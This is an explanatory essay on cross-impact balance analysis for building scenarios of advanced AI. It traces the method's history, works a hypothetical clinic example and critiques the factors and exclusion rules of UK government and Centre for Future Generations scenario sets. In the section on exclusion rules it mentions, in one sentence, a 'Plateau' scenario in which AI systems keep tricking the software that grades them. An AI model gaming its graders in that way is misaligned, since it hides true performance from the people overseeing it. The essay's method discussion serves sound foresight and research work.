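# Cross-impact balance analysis for scenarios of advanced AI: how it works and where its assumptions fail

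## What the method is for and where it came from

Cross-impact balance analysis, or CIB, is a method for building scenarios from expert judgements. The experts list the factors that matter and a few values each could take, then score how strongly each value of one factor promotes or hinders each value of another. A computer then searches for combinations in which each factor has the value that the others, on balance, promote most strongly. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed the method in 2001 for a study of electricity markets, and its users have mostly applied it to energy, climate and sustainability.

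Advanced AI seems well suited to cross-impact balance analysis. How capable the systems become, how governments regulate them and how widely firms deploy them all depend on one another, and nobody has reliable equations for these relationships.

### Scenario sets and forecasts

A forecaster says what will probably happen, giving a date, a quantity or a probability such as 70 per cent. A scenario set describes a handful of different futures, each of which should make sense as a whole, usually without assigning them probabilities. Planners use the set to test decisions. They may find, for example, that a law works in only one of five futures, which is useful to know before passing it. *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2023) describes scenarios as sketches of alternative futures that organisations can use to examine the prospects of their plans.

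Readers can check a forecast once its date has passed. Scenarios are harder to check, so readers mainly have to judge whether each one is internally consistent and whether the set leaves out something important. Both are difficult to judge because the number of combinations multiplies with each added factor. Nine yes-or-no factors give 2⁹, or 512, combinations. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) uses fifteen factors with three values each to study Germany's energy transition, which gives 3¹⁵, or 14,348,907, combinations. A person who spent one minute on each, without breaks, would need about 27 years.

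The number of influences between factors also grows, though more slowly. Ten factors have 90 possible influences on one another, and Weimer-Jehle estimates that about half of them matter in a typical study, so a person building a scenario in their head would have to weigh about 45 relationships at once. The psychologist George Miller put the number of interacting items that people can handle reliably at seven, plus or minus two, and later research suggests that the limit is lower.

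### A doctor's surgery with an AI tool

In a hypothetical doctor's surgery, an AI tool suggests diagnoses. The tool is either reliable or error-prone, the rules on its use are either strict or light, and the doctors use it either routinely or rarely. In CIB, each of these three factors is a *descriptor*, each value it can take is a *state*, and a *scenario* is a choice of one state for every descriptor. Three descriptors with two states each make eight scenarios.

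Suppose experts in the field agree on a few influences. Regulators tighten the rules when the tool makes errors and relax them when it is reliable. Doctors are more willing to use the tool if it is reliable or lightly regulated, and less willing if it makes errors or the rules are strict. Routine use gives the developers corrections that make the tool more reliable, but its errors go unfixed if doctors rarely use it.

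In another scenario, an error-prone tool is in routine use under light rules. The rules are out of place, because the errors favour strict rules and nothing else in the scenario favours light ones. If the regulator tightens them, routine use is out of place, since doctors now have two reasons to avoid the tool. If use then becomes rare, the scenario is *internally consistent*, which in CIB means that every descriptor is in the state that the others, taken together, favour most. The errors sustain the strict rules, the rules and the errors keep use rare, and rare use leaves the errors unfixed. A reliable tool in routine use under light rules is also consistent. The other six scenarios each have at least one descriptor out of place.

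A consistent scenario is not necessarily desirable or likely. A surgery with a bad tool that nobody uses enough to improve is stuck, and the scenario is consistent because the surgery is stuck. The reasoning above also doesn't show how likely the surgery is to end up in either of the two consistent futures.

### Intuition and the two-by-two grid

Most scenario writers use less formal methods than cross-impact balance analysis. Herman Kahn, who created the modern scenario in the 1950s and 1960s, believed that the important thing was to think about the problem and that construction techniques hindered imagination. The "intuitive logics" school that followed him builds scenarios through expert discussions. Weimer-Jehle credits it with the first great successes of scenario work, including Shell's scenarios on the eve of the oil crisis, and considers it still by far the most widely used approach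 outside science.

A familiar product of such discussions is the two-by-two grid. The group picks the two factors that seem most important and most uncertain, gives each two values, and writes a story for each of the four squares. People remember four stories, but everything else about the future has to fit inside them. *N-factorial scenarios. A systems-theoretical approach to scenario-planning* makes this complaint even about more sophisticated designs, which often come down to two key factors in a four-square matrix. With AI, a group might choose fast or slow progress in capability for one axis and strict or light regulation for the other. Because deployment has no axis, whoever writes the "fast and strict" square decides how widely firms deploy the systems, and a reader cannot see which influences the writer weighed.

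The case for handing this part of the work to an algorithm rests partly on an analogy from psychology. In 1954 Paul Meehl started a long dispute over whether experts in a case conference or a fixed formula better predict outcomes such as whether an offender will reoffend, and the evidence came to favour the formula. Following the scenario researcher Vanessa Schweizer, Weimer-Jehle compares the scenario workshop to the case conference and CIB to the formula. The comparison is fair in that a program applies the same test to every combination, however many there are. But psychologists could check predictions against who actually reoffended, and nobody has a similar record for scenario sets, so the analogy gives no reason to think that a scenario which passes the test is closer to the truth.

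### Cross-impact analysis in the 1960s

CIB's direct ancestor began as a promotional gift. In 1966 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer asked whether forecasts could be based on people's perceptions of how future events affect each other. Helmer had helped develop the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts answers questions anonymously, sees a summary of the answers and revises its own. *AXIOM Method for Cross-Impact Modeling and Analysis* (Panula-Ontto, 2016) explains that Delphi had no way to analyse interactions between the events the panel was judging, and that the early cross-impact work was meant to supply one.

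Gordon (1994) recounts in *Cross-Impact Method* that he and Helmer then designed a game called *Future* for the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company, which gave away many thousands of copies around its hundredth anniversary. Each card gave a possible event and its probability, which was largely Gordon and Helmer's own guess. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to determine whether the event occurred. If it did, they turned the card over to find its cross-impacts, which were changes to the probabilities of other events. For example, the probability of event 12 might rise by 10 per cent and that of event 53 fall by 15. The cards for events that had happened formed one pile, which was the scenario at the end of the game. Players could also "invest" in an event they wanted, and the cleverest investment was often in another event two or three steps earlier in the chain of impacts leading to it.

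In 1968 Gordon and his colleague Hayward programmed the game at the University of California, Los Angeles. The computer played it many times and counted how often each event occurred. These counts gave each event a new probability that took the other events into account.

For every pair of events, the experts answered the question "If event m occurs, what is the new probability of event n?" Their answers could easily break the laws of probability. Suppose that event n has a probability of 0.50 and event m one of 0.60. In a hundred imagined futures, n happens in 50 and m in 60, so both happen in at least 10 and at most 50. The probability of n given m therefore has to lie between 10/60 and 50/60, or about 0.17 and 0.83. An expert who answers 0.1 has contradicted an earlier answer. Gordon counted finding such contradictions among the main benefits of the exercise, since the experts learn something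 when they resolve them. He also acknowledged that ten events require 90 conditional judgements and forty require 1,560, so the experts may well tire, and that nobody had proved that people judge conditional probabilities any better than plain ones.

Some critics had a more basic objection. They argued that expert judgements were not a suitable basis for complex quantitative calculations, as Weimer-Jehle (2009) reports in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*. Gordon's teaching example on the chemical industry illustrates the problem. He assumes that chemists are certain to end up doing much of their research by computer, reruns the program, and finds that the chance of a sixfold growth in the use of plastics falls from 0.15 to 0.14. The inputs were round guesses, so no expert could defend a difference that small.

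Variants such as KSIM, SMIC and BASICS followed through the 1970s and 1980s. Panula-Ontto found that the whole family of methods was little known and rarely used, and suspected that this was due to a shortage of practical software, opaque documentation and inherent limits of the techniques.

### What Weimer-Jehle changed

Weimer-Jehle kept the table of pairwise judgements and dropped the probabilities. He first used the new method in a study by the Center for Technology Assessment in Baden-Württemberg on the liberalisation of European electricity markets, and he published a full account in 2006. Experts judge whether one state promotes or restricts another and how strongly, usually in whole numbers from −3 to +3, instead of estimating that an event's probability rises from, say, 0.20 to 0.30. For each scenario, a program adds up the scores that each state receives and checks that no descriptor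 has an alternative state with a higher total. A later section works through this test in numbers. The output is a list of consistent scenarios, without probabilities.

This partly answers the old criticism. The arithmetic is addition, so a reader who dislikes a result can trace it to the scores that produced it, but those scores are still opinions. Researchers also apply CIB to successive periods to build pathways into the future. Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, adds ways to study disruptions along such pathways, but warns that the work remains "structured expert judgement" and that the trajectories should not be treated as policy-grade results. Some researchers have gone back to probabilities because they need estimates of risk, as in *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022).

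CIB also avoided the shortage of software. ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, at the University of Stuttgart, maintains the free program ScenarioWizard, which in 2023 was used for nearly all published CIB work. Ross uses the open-source package PyCIB, and the University of Bern's *Prophesy* (2025) is an Excel add-in.

The method's typical subjects are still energy, climate and sustainability, but the ZIRIUS project list also includes water supply in Lima, obesity in young people and threats to the medicine supply chain. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes a model of the world's interlocking crises in which each global system is a descriptor. AI is now also used as a tool for applying the method. For their German study, Ross and Ross used a single language model instead of a human panel. The model played five experts, who argued with each other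 and then agreed on the descriptors, the states and every score.

### Compatibility and influence

Large scenario projects on AI itself, such as those of the UK government and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, have used morphological analysis rather than CIB. Like CIB, it starts with a list of factors and a few values for each. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, gives the example of seven factors with six values each, which make 279,936 combinations. The analysts then judge whether each pair of values can coexist. They strike out every combination that contains an incompatible pair, which typically removes 90 or even 99 per cent of the total.

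Whether two states can coexist is a different question from whether one pushes towards the other, and the answers can differ widely. In the surgery example, an error-prone tool can coexist with light rules, as it often does when a technology is new. It can also coexist with routine use, and light rules and routine use go together easily. Because none of the pairs in the example is impossible, a test of coexistence lets all eight scenarios through, while the test of influence left only two.

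A morphological analyst could be stricter, because Ritchey allows analysts to strike out pairs that are highly implausible in practice as well as pairs that are logically contradictory. An analyst might well strike out "error-prone" with "routine use" as implausible, but the mark in the table would not show why. Ritchey states that the judgement involves no direction or causality. Half a table is therefore enough, because if A can coexist with B, then B can coexist with A. Influence does have a direction, since in the surgery strict rules discourage use but rare use has no effect on the rules.

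CIB has its own weakness here, because it adds up scores, so no single negative score can rule out a pair of states. If one state hinders another with −3 and two further states each promote it with +2, the hindered state still has a net score of +1. Two contradictory states could therefore appear together in a consistent scenario if enough other influences promoted them. Analysts can guard against this by banning such pairs outright, and the procedure of Ross and Ross includes a step for forbidden combinations of states.

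Directed influences also take more work to collect. Fifteen descriptors with three states each form 105 pairs, which require 945 judgements of coexistence or 1,890 of influence, and each judgement of influence is a claim about cause and effect that someone may have to defend. But directed influences let the analyst find effects that nobody entered in the table. Weimer-Jehle gives the example of five acquaintances, each of whom may approve of a proposal, reject it or not care. They influence one another to different degrees, and one of them tends to take the opposite side from another. Of the 243 possible combinations of opinion, two are consistent. In both, Tom and Ray think alike, although neither directly influences the other.

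AI is full of indirect effects of this sort, which makes the method attractive, but a table of pairwise influences may not be able to represent AI capability, regulation and deployment. In the example of the surgery, strict rules discouraged use of the tool. If the rules amounted to a certificate of safety, however, they might reassure doctors who had distrusted the tool, and whether they did could depend on how reliable it was. This influence involves three factors, and a table of pairs has no cell for it. Gordon had noticed the same gap in his own method. He observed that the interactions that matter in the real world may involve triplets or more, and that asking experts about all of them would increase the work tremendously.

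## Choosing the factors and their possible states

Before experts can score any influences, someone has to decide which factors go into the table and which states each can take. The program can only search combinations of these states. A doubtful score is easy to change later, but adding a missing factor means going back to the experts with new questions.

### Rules for descriptors and states

The states of a descriptor must be mutually exclusive and cover every case. A scenario has exactly one state per descriptor, so an analyst cannot describe a scenario in which two states hold at once or none does. In the surgery example, "strict" and "light" cover every case only if "light" includes having no rules at all. The analyst would need to state this, because otherwise one expert might picture a short checklist and another no rules, and they would be scoring different things.

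Otherwise, Weimer-Jehle lets analysts choose how many states each descriptor has. His teaching example, an imaginary country called Somewhereland, has five descriptors with three states and one with two, which makes 486 possible scenarios. The states can be steps on a scale, such as low, medium and high, or alternatives with no order, such as which party governs.

Scoring also requires a fixed time horizon. Whether job losses lead to strict rules on AI, for example, depends on whether politicians have two years to react or twenty. Ross and Ross set their horizon at 2025 to 2050, while the British government's AI scenarios all describe 2030.

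The number of descriptors has to stay small because each can influence all the others. With N descriptors of s states each, the experts have to give N(N−1)s² scores. Nine yes-or-no descriptors need 288 scores. Six descriptors need 270 with three states each and 750 with five, so adding states can require as many extra scores as adding several descriptors.

People who build scenarios often want their factors to be "independent", which can mean two things. Factors are logically independent if any state of one can be combined with any state of another without a contradiction in terms. They are causally independent if neither affects the other. CIB works best when factors are logically independent. If they were also causally independent, the method would be useless, because every score in the matrix would be zero, so every state would tie with its alternatives and every scenario would count as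 consistent. Both large AI scenario projects asked for independent factors, and the Centre for Future Generations explicitly meant causal independence.

### The UK government's scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) began as a quick project for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, with advice from more than 70 experts. The team picked five factors that seemed important and highly uncertain: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. For each, they described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations.

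*AI Scenarios 2030*, the Government Office for Science's June 2026 update, describes how the team tested each outcome against every other and removed the combinations that looked implausible or incoherent, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

None of the five published scenarios is one of the 32 combinations. The office scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every factor, and all five have at least one score between the extremes. "AI 'Wild West'", for example, has 3 for capability, 5 for access, 2 for safety, 3 for use and 2 for global cooperation. The team tested combinations of extremes and then wrote scenarios with intermediate scores, so the pruning is only indirect evidence that the published combinations are consistent. Global cooperation never scores above 3 in the 2023 set, partly because the office deliberately avoided scenarios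 that were largely benign.

For the 2026 update, the office kept the method and most of the factors. It separated job displacement from adoption, to distinguish AI's effect on people's jobs from how widely they use it, and moved constraints such as computing power into capability. Six factors on five-point scales give 5⁶, or 15,625, possible combinations, and the office wrote up five of them.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
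|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These axes would need more work before use in CIB. The office defines only the two ends of each, so an expert asked how "adoption 4" affects security would have to guess what 4 means. Capability takes only the values 1, 3 and 5, which suggests that three well-described states would have been enough.

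Some axes also combine several variables. The access axis covers how many companies and countries compete at the frontier, how far open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) trail closed ones, what AI costs and how freely developers release it. At the bottom of the axis, a few companies dominate and high costs limit the public's access. In Transformation Economy, which scores 1, two American companies dominate but AI is affordable for most applications. This combination is plausible, but no point on the axis describes it.

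According to the office's glossary, axes should be "independent of each other", but an annex to the same document lists how they affect one another. Higher capability tends to lower security, because safety measures lag behind, and to lower cooperation, because it feeds an arms race. Higher security encourages adoption, because institutions want systems they can rely on. The annex is close to a cross-impact matrix written in words. The office used it to write coherent stories, whereas a CIB analyst would have turned it into scores and tested all 15,625 combinations.

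### Nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations worked on its scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025. Its team started with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI, such as where to invest billions or whether to sign a treaty, and kept nine. Each is a question with a yes-or-no answer:

- **Useful agents:** can AI reliably carry out common office tasks of more than five steps?
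- **Automated AI research:** can AI agents make the whole of AI research and development at least three times faster?
- **Guardrails:** do the safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse?
- **Scalable alignment:** is there a known method for making AI share its developer's goals, even when humans can no longer judge its work?
- **Narrow US lead:** is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
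- **Clear front-runner:** is one developer at least a year ahead of its competitors?
- **Powerful open-weight models:** can anyone download a model whose training took more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations?
- **Escalating rivalry:** have the US and Chinese governments both launched huge projects to beat each other to a decisive advantage?
- **Safety agreement:** have at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, agreed binding limits on developing the most powerful models?

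The definitions give no date by which the answer has to be yes, and the stories end in different years, one in 2032.

Nine such questions have 512 possible sets of answers. For *Advanced AI* (2025), Özcan, Juijn and colleagues looked at pairs and triplets of answers and discarded combinations they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They grouped the rest into about ten storylines and revised these with comments from 20 outside experts. The result was five scenarios with ten endings in total.

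When a single step discards combinations for any of three reasons, the pruning is hard to check. A future that is irrelevant to policymakers can still happen, and someone who later asks why it is missing needs to know which reason applied.

### Checking the exclusion rules

The Centre printed four of its exclusion rules. Applied literally, they leave 210 of the 512 combinations. At least three of them have problems.

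One rule excludes worlds with a clear front-runner and a narrow US lead but no safety agreement. The table of parameters defines a "narrow" lead as *less than* a year, but the explanation of the rule defines it as *at least* a year. Under the first definition, the rule mostly makes sense, because an American front-runner is a year ahead of everyone, including the Chinese, so the US lead cannot also be under a year. Under the second, any American front-runner has a "narrow" lead, so the rule excludes every world in which an American company is far ahead and there is no safety agreement. The first definition is presumably the intended one.

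Even that definition fails if a Chinese developer is three years ahead, because the American one would still be "less than a year ahead" and the answer would be yes. A descriptor with three states would fix this: America ahead by a year or more, the two less than a year apart, and China ahead by a year or more.

The code for the rule on open-weight models excludes the wrong worlds. The Centre for Future Generations says it left out worlds where powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse, because misuse matters more to policymakers. But the code beside this explanation excludes open-weight models combined with failed guardrails, which are the worlds the team wanted to keep. Correcting the code would replace 70 of the 210 remaining combinations with 70 others.

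A third rule excludes worlds with neither automated AI research nor scalable alignment, because the team reasoned that alignment matters less when AI is less capable. That would be a good reason to merge the two answers on alignment in low-capability worlds. Taken literally, though, the rule keeps only the low-capability worlds that have scalable alignment. It excludes the world as it was when the team was writing, and apparently also the Plateau, one of the five published scenarios, in which progress stalls and AI systems keep tricking the software that grades them.

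The remaining rule excludes an arms race without automated AI research, on the assumption that governments would not treat AI as a top security priority without such automation. This is a debatable claim about influence, since governments can race because they expect automated research, before it exists. In CIB, the claim would be a negative score that other influences could outweigh.

These slips may have done little harm, since the team describes its approach as pragmatic and the stories changed a good deal after the pruning. CIB would not have prevented them. With nine yes-or-no descriptors, each descriptor is involved in 64 of the 288 scores. If half the experts read "narrow" as "wide", those 64 scores would be meaningless, but the program would still add them up.

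### The factors that the Centre set aside

The Centre cut 25 parameters to nine mainly by filtering for "causal independence". It kept factors that were as causally independent of one another as possible and set aside those that seemed too far "upstream" or "downstream". Its published lists include 13 rejected factors.

Public backlash was excluded as an upstream factor because it makes a halt to development and a safety agreement more likely. It was defined as more than 70 per cent of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress. Rapid uptake was excluded as a downstream factor because it depends on capability, alignment, competition and which companies lead. Job loss was excluded because it depends largely on how autonomous AI becomes.

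This filter is reasonable for morphological analysis, because factors that depend heavily on one another generate many implausible combinations that somebody has to find and remove by hand. In CIB, that dependence would be a reason to include the factors, since the impact balance is designed to handle cases such as a factor that depends on four others and may affect them in turn.

An analyst using CIB can safely leave out a descriptor that receives influences but sends none, because no other descriptor's scores depend on it. Weimer-Jehle shows how to work out its state afterwards. A descriptor that sends influences but receives none should stay in. All its states score zero, so none is ever inconsistent, and the analyst can set it by hand.

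Uptake and backlash don't fit either description. In the Plateau scenario of Özcan and colleagues, private funding for new training facilities dries up partly because AI applications haven't transformed the economy quickly, so uptake affects capability. In one of that scenario's endings, "Decentralised Mayhem", hackers exploit an open-weight model, public concern turns into outrage at the whole AI sector, protests break out in major capitals, and governments ban the open publication of large models. Backlash is therefore a result and possibly also a cause. The story depends on it, although it wasn't one of the factors combined to produce the scenario.

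The nine remaining parameters are not independent either. According to the Centre's notes, misuse can make an arms race or a treaty more likely, a front-runner has more time to work on alignment, and open-weight models limit how far anyone can get ahead.

Restoring backlash, uptake and job loss as yes-or-no descriptors would raise the number of scores from 288 to 528. That is a lot of work, but much less than Ross and Ross's 1,890 scores. Broll and Blumberg's *Constructing Consistent Energy Scenarios using Cross Impact Matrices* limited the work in another way. It narrowed many possible factors to a few key drivers, then built four consistent scenarios up to 2050. This kept the experts' workload small without requiring the drivers to be unrelated.

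### Replacing the workshop with a survey

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, used a much larger model, with 14 factors and 15,116,544 possible combinations of states. The factors include the speed of the transition to advanced AI, who builds it and how well governments cooperate. They report 47 states, but their results table lists 46, which is consistent with the number of combinations. They used surveys instead of a workshop, asking people to rate each state for impact and likelihood, and received 42 completed surveys on impact and 79 on likelihood.

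The respondents rated each state separately, so nobody judged whether two states fit together or whether one promotes the other. The value for each pair is the average of its two states' ratings. The study also treats correlations between ratings, some above 0.99, as signs of interdependence. But two ratings can rise and fall together because the same people worry about both states, so the correlations cannot replace judgements of influence.

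The survey also shows why the rules for states matter. Kilian and colleagues acknowledge that not all their categories are mutually exclusive, which bothered some participants. The three timelines for advanced AI (under 20 years, 20 to 40 years and over 40 years) are mutually exclusive, but their likelihood ratings were 42, 66 and 43 per cent, which add up to 151. A timeline is also an awkward descriptor for CIB. With a horizon of 2050, an analyst would ask what AI can do by then, and "over 40 years" would become "not yet".

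### Capability is uneven

All three projects treat overall capability largely as a single scale from low to high, but AI's abilities are uneven, and the Government Office for Science itself calls progress "jagged". Even in Slow Burn, where capability scores 1, AI outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity but trails skilled people in negotiation, strategy and open-ended work.

A single scale for AI capability hides differences between skills that affect the scores. Skill at finding software flaws affects security, skill at routine office work affects jobs, and skill at AI research affects capability itself. An expert asked how "high capability" influences employment has to imagine a particular mixture of skills, and the next expert may imagine a different one.

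An analyst could split the descriptor, for example by replacing capability with three descriptors: skill at tasks whose results a computer can check, skill at open-ended desk work and skill at physical work. With three states per descriptor, the UK set would grow from six descriptors and 270 scores to eight and 504. The new descriptors would also be hard to score against each other. Coding and legal reasoning may improve together because both benefit from larger training runs, without either causing the other. If the matrix has no descriptor for training runs, the experts must either leave out the connection or enter it as an influence that doesn't exist.

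The analyst can avoid adding scores by keeping one descriptor and making its states profiles instead of levels, for example "superhuman only where results are checkable", "competent at most desk work" and "better than experts at nearly everything". But the three profiles no longer cover every case. A system that negotiates brilliantly but programs badly would fit none of them, so the analyst has to assume that nobody will build one.

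### The scale moves

On the UK's 2026 scale, the Government Office for Science specifies that the lowest capability score, 1, still means systems "substantially more capable" than today's. It cites the testing organisation METR, which measures the length of software tasks that a leading model can complete in about half of its attempts, based on how long the tasks take people. This length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

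That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling roughly every three months. The office also cites an earlier estimate of a doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the figure would have reached only about 40 minutes. The measure covers software tasks completed at partial reliability and is weak evidence about messier work. But if a team had defined "high capability" in early 2024 as completing a full day's programming task, its top state would have become ordinary in two years.

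A capability score of 4 in the 2023 set therefore means something different from a 4 in the 2026 set, so the two are not directly comparable. CIB has a further difficulty, because the experts' scores depend on what the states mean. If the meaning of the capability states changes in a matrix of six descriptors with five states each, 250 of the 750 scores need to be reviewed.

Defining states by their outcomes can slow this down, and the office partly does so. In its three capability trajectories, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, matches most people at most tasks, or outperforms experts at virtually all tasks. These definitions remain usable when new models arrive, because human abilities change slowly.

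States defined by outcomes tend to overlap with other descriptors. In Augmented Growth, the description of capability includes errors so rare that AI "has garnered trust", but trust is part of adoption. If high capability includes trust by definition, the experts can no longer ask whether capable AI might be distrusted, and the matrix will show a strong link between capability and adoption that comes partly from the wording. "AI can do most of what a remote worker does" is a safer outcome to use than "AI does most remote work", because it leaves open whether employers use the AI.

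### Thresholds get crossed

Events can settle a yes-or-no parameter, which is then no longer uncertain. One of the Centre's original 25 parameters was the outcome of the American presidential election of November 2024, which was known five months before the project's cutoff date. The threshold for rapid uptake was a billion weekly AI users. According to the Government Office for Science, ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and the number had been doubling every seven months. The world has probably crossed the threshold since then, although the office gives no later count to confirm it.

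For some of the nine core parameters, the evidence in the June 2026 review by the Government Office for Science points to a clear answer. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, which match closed ones after about three months, so the American lead is narrow by the definition in the Centre's table, though not by the one in its exclusion rule. The leading developers are close together, so there is no clear front-runner. No known method reliably aligns models with what their operators intend, so nobody has achieved scalable alignment. The review describes growing rivalry between states and nothing resembling a binding agreement to restrict development.

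The other core parameters are harder to settle:

- **Useful agents:** models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the requirement of more than five steps is far behind them. Whether they do ordinary office tasks "reliably" depends on a failure rate that the definition doesn't give.
- **Automated AI research:** developers use AI to speed up important parts of their research, but the threshold is a threefold acceleration of the whole process, which is much harder to measure.
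- **Open-weight models:** the threshold is an amount of computation. A model can match its rivals with less, so the three-month lag doesn't show whether anyone has released one above 10²⁷ operations. It does suggest that the thing people worried about, powerful models in everyone's hands, can arrive without the threshold being crossed.
- **Escalating rivalry:** the definition accepts large investments, nationalisation or a far-reaching public-private partnership, but both governments must also be seeking a decisive advantage. Budgets are public and motives mostly aren't.
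- **Guardrails:** a catastrophe would show that they were insufficient, but a quiet year doesn't show that they are sufficient.

Once a threshold has clearly been crossed, the analyst can fix the descriptor in its new state; deleting it is usually wrong because it still influences the others. Fixing it keeps its scores in the sums and, for a yes-or-no descriptor, halves the number of combinations. The UK's Department of Health and Social Care did something similar when it adapted the government's scenarios for its own planning. It treated high AI capability as a baseline and varied the other factors, so it kept only three of the five scenarios and did not test what would happen if progress slowed.

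Another option is to raise the threshold, for example from a threefold to a tenfold acceleration of research. This makes the descriptor uncertain again, but its scores are then out of date and new results can't be compared with the old ones. Relative thresholds, such as a lead of one year, last longer, but they can be crossed repeatedly in either direction, so they need a date even more than other thresholds do.

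### What is left out stays out

If the matrix has no descriptor for public opinion, no consistent scenario will include a public revolt against AI, however likely one is. The Government Office for Science includes public sentiment in its adoption factor, but it assumes in all five scenarios that neither regulation nor public backlash stops the spread of AI. It acknowledges elsewhere that trust could be among the most important influences on adoption. The scenarios also leave out new UK government policies, so that officials can use them to test policies.

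Omitting a descriptor also distorts the remaining scores. Suppose that AI causes job losses, which anger voters, who then elect politicians who restrict AI. Without descriptors for jobs and public opinion, the experts have to compress this chain into a single score for the influence of capability on regulation. They would have to trace the indirect effects in their heads, which the matrix was supposed to do for them. If they don't think of the chain, the score will leave out its effect, and nothing in the matrix will show that it is missing.

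Adding descriptors is the direct remedy, but each new one requires more scores than the last. A sixteenth three-state descriptor would add 270 scores to the 1,890 that Ross and Ross needed for fifteen. Analysts can add fewer by treating outside events, such as a global recession or a blockade of Taiwan, as switches that influence other descriptors but are not influenced by them. A three-state switch would add 135 scores. This works only if the event is really external. The Centre for Future Generations listed a Taiwan crisis among its upstream factors but noted that China might act because it feared falling behind in AI, in which case the switch would also need scores for incoming influences.

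A list of descriptors can't include a factor that nobody has thought of. The UK office tries to compensate by having officials test their plans against shocks as well as scenarios: policies that fail, trends that stop and unexpected events. An analyst using CIB could do the same after running the program, but people would have to imagine the shocks, and the analyst would have no impact balances for checking whether they fit.

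## Scoring how factors influence one another

Once the experts have a list of descriptors and states, they fill in a table of scores called the cross-impact matrix. The program adds up whatever scores they enter, so an expert who misunderstands a question can change the scenarios without causing a visible error.

### The question behind each score

Stankov, Useche and colleagues (2021), in *Using cause-effect graphs to elicit expert knowledge for cross-impact balance analysis*, quote the standard question in a study of diet, transport and health in Latin American cities. Experts are given a single fact, such as high car use, and asked whether, because of the direct influence of car use on physical activity, this fact is a hint that physical activity is low or that it is not low. The first answer is given positive points and the second negative points.

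Suppose, for example, that all you know about 2030 is that AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Considering only the direct influence of capability on deployment, is this a hint that AI is in use throughout the economy or that it isn't?

The condition "all you know" is meant to stop experts from filling in the rest of a familiar story. Someone who pictures extremely capable AI may also picture an arms race and lax rules, but those have their own rows in the matrix. To give a "hint", experts need to judge only the direction and rough strength of an influence, not a probability.

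Stankov and colleagues found that experts tire of answering many slightly different versions of this question, so they split it in two. The interviewer first asks whether one factor directly influences the other. If not, the interviewer enters zeros for the whole pair. If so, the expert picks the graph that best shows the relationship, and the interviewer puts the choice into words so that the expert can correct it. One graph covers both the high and low states of the influencing factor, which would otherwise need separate ratings.

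The graphs also guard against the common shortcut of assuming that opposite states have equal and opposite effects. An expert who has scored high car use +2 for promoting low physical activity may then give low car use −2 without much thought. But influences are often lopsided. In Weimer-Jehle's example of the five acquaintances, Nancy takes notice of Helen's opinion only when Helen approves of something. Similarly, a serious AI accident might lead to strict rules within months, while a year without accidents might do little to remove them.

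### What the numbers mean

Weimer-Jehle considers a scale from −3 to +3 sufficient in most cases, though higher numbers can be used for exceptionally strong influences. Stankov and colleagues used −2 to +2. The choice matters because the program adds the scores. Two weak influences balance a strong one on the shorter scale, but it takes three on the longer scale. Experts choosing between "weak" and "strong" probably don't have this arithmetic in mind.

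The scores also need a common unit. A +2 from capability has to represent exactly as strong an influence as a +2 from regulation, even if an engineer gave the first score and a lawyer the second. Analysts can make the scores more comparable by agreeing on an example influence for each number before scoring starts, but the comparison will still be rough.

Weimer-Jehle recommends that the scores in a row, which describe one state's influence on all the states of one target, sum to zero, since promoting one state means restricting its alternatives. If international rivalry has a score of +2 for its influence on light regulation, for instance, its scores for moderate and strict regulation might be 0 and −2. The program also works without this rule. He proves that adding the same number to every score in a row doesn't change the results, because the totals of all the target's states rise or fall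 by the same amount. A row of +3, 0, 0 is equivalent to +2, −1, −1.

Only the gaps between the scores matter, so analysts have to be careful when they adjust a row to sum to zero. If an expert gives +2, 0, 0 and the analyst changes it to +2, −1, −1, the gap between the first state and the others grows from two points to three, which makes the influence stronger than the expert said.

### Direct influences only

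Experts score only direct influences, because the program calculates the indirect ones by combining scores. If an expert also scores an indirect influence, it counts twice.

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. Suppose regulation can be strict or light, and any score given to strict regulation counts equally in the opposite direction for light regulation. Widespread deployment gives strict regulation +2 and intense international rivalry gives it −3. Strict regulation totals −1 and light regulation +1, so light regulation wins. An expert then scores the influence of AI capability on regulation. She reasons that capable AI will spread and that widespread AI will lead to rules, so she gives strict regulation another +2. Strict regulation now wins with +1 against −1, but only because she counted the influence of deployment, which was already in the matrix, a second time.

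The error is worse in scenarios where the chain is broken. If AI is highly capable but hardly anyone deploys it, her +2 still counts towards strict rules, even though the widespread use that justified the score is absent.

An expert can check whether an influence is direct by imagining that the descriptor in between stays fixed. Highly capable AI might still lead to strict rules if deployment stayed low, perhaps because legislators feared that criminals would misuse a single powerful model. That direct influence deserves a score, but the score should exclude any effect that works through deployment.

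Whether an influence is direct depends on which descriptors are on the list. If A affects C through B, but B is not on the list, the effect has to be scored as a direct influence of A on C. Adding a descriptor late in a project therefore means reviewing old scores as well as collecting new ones.

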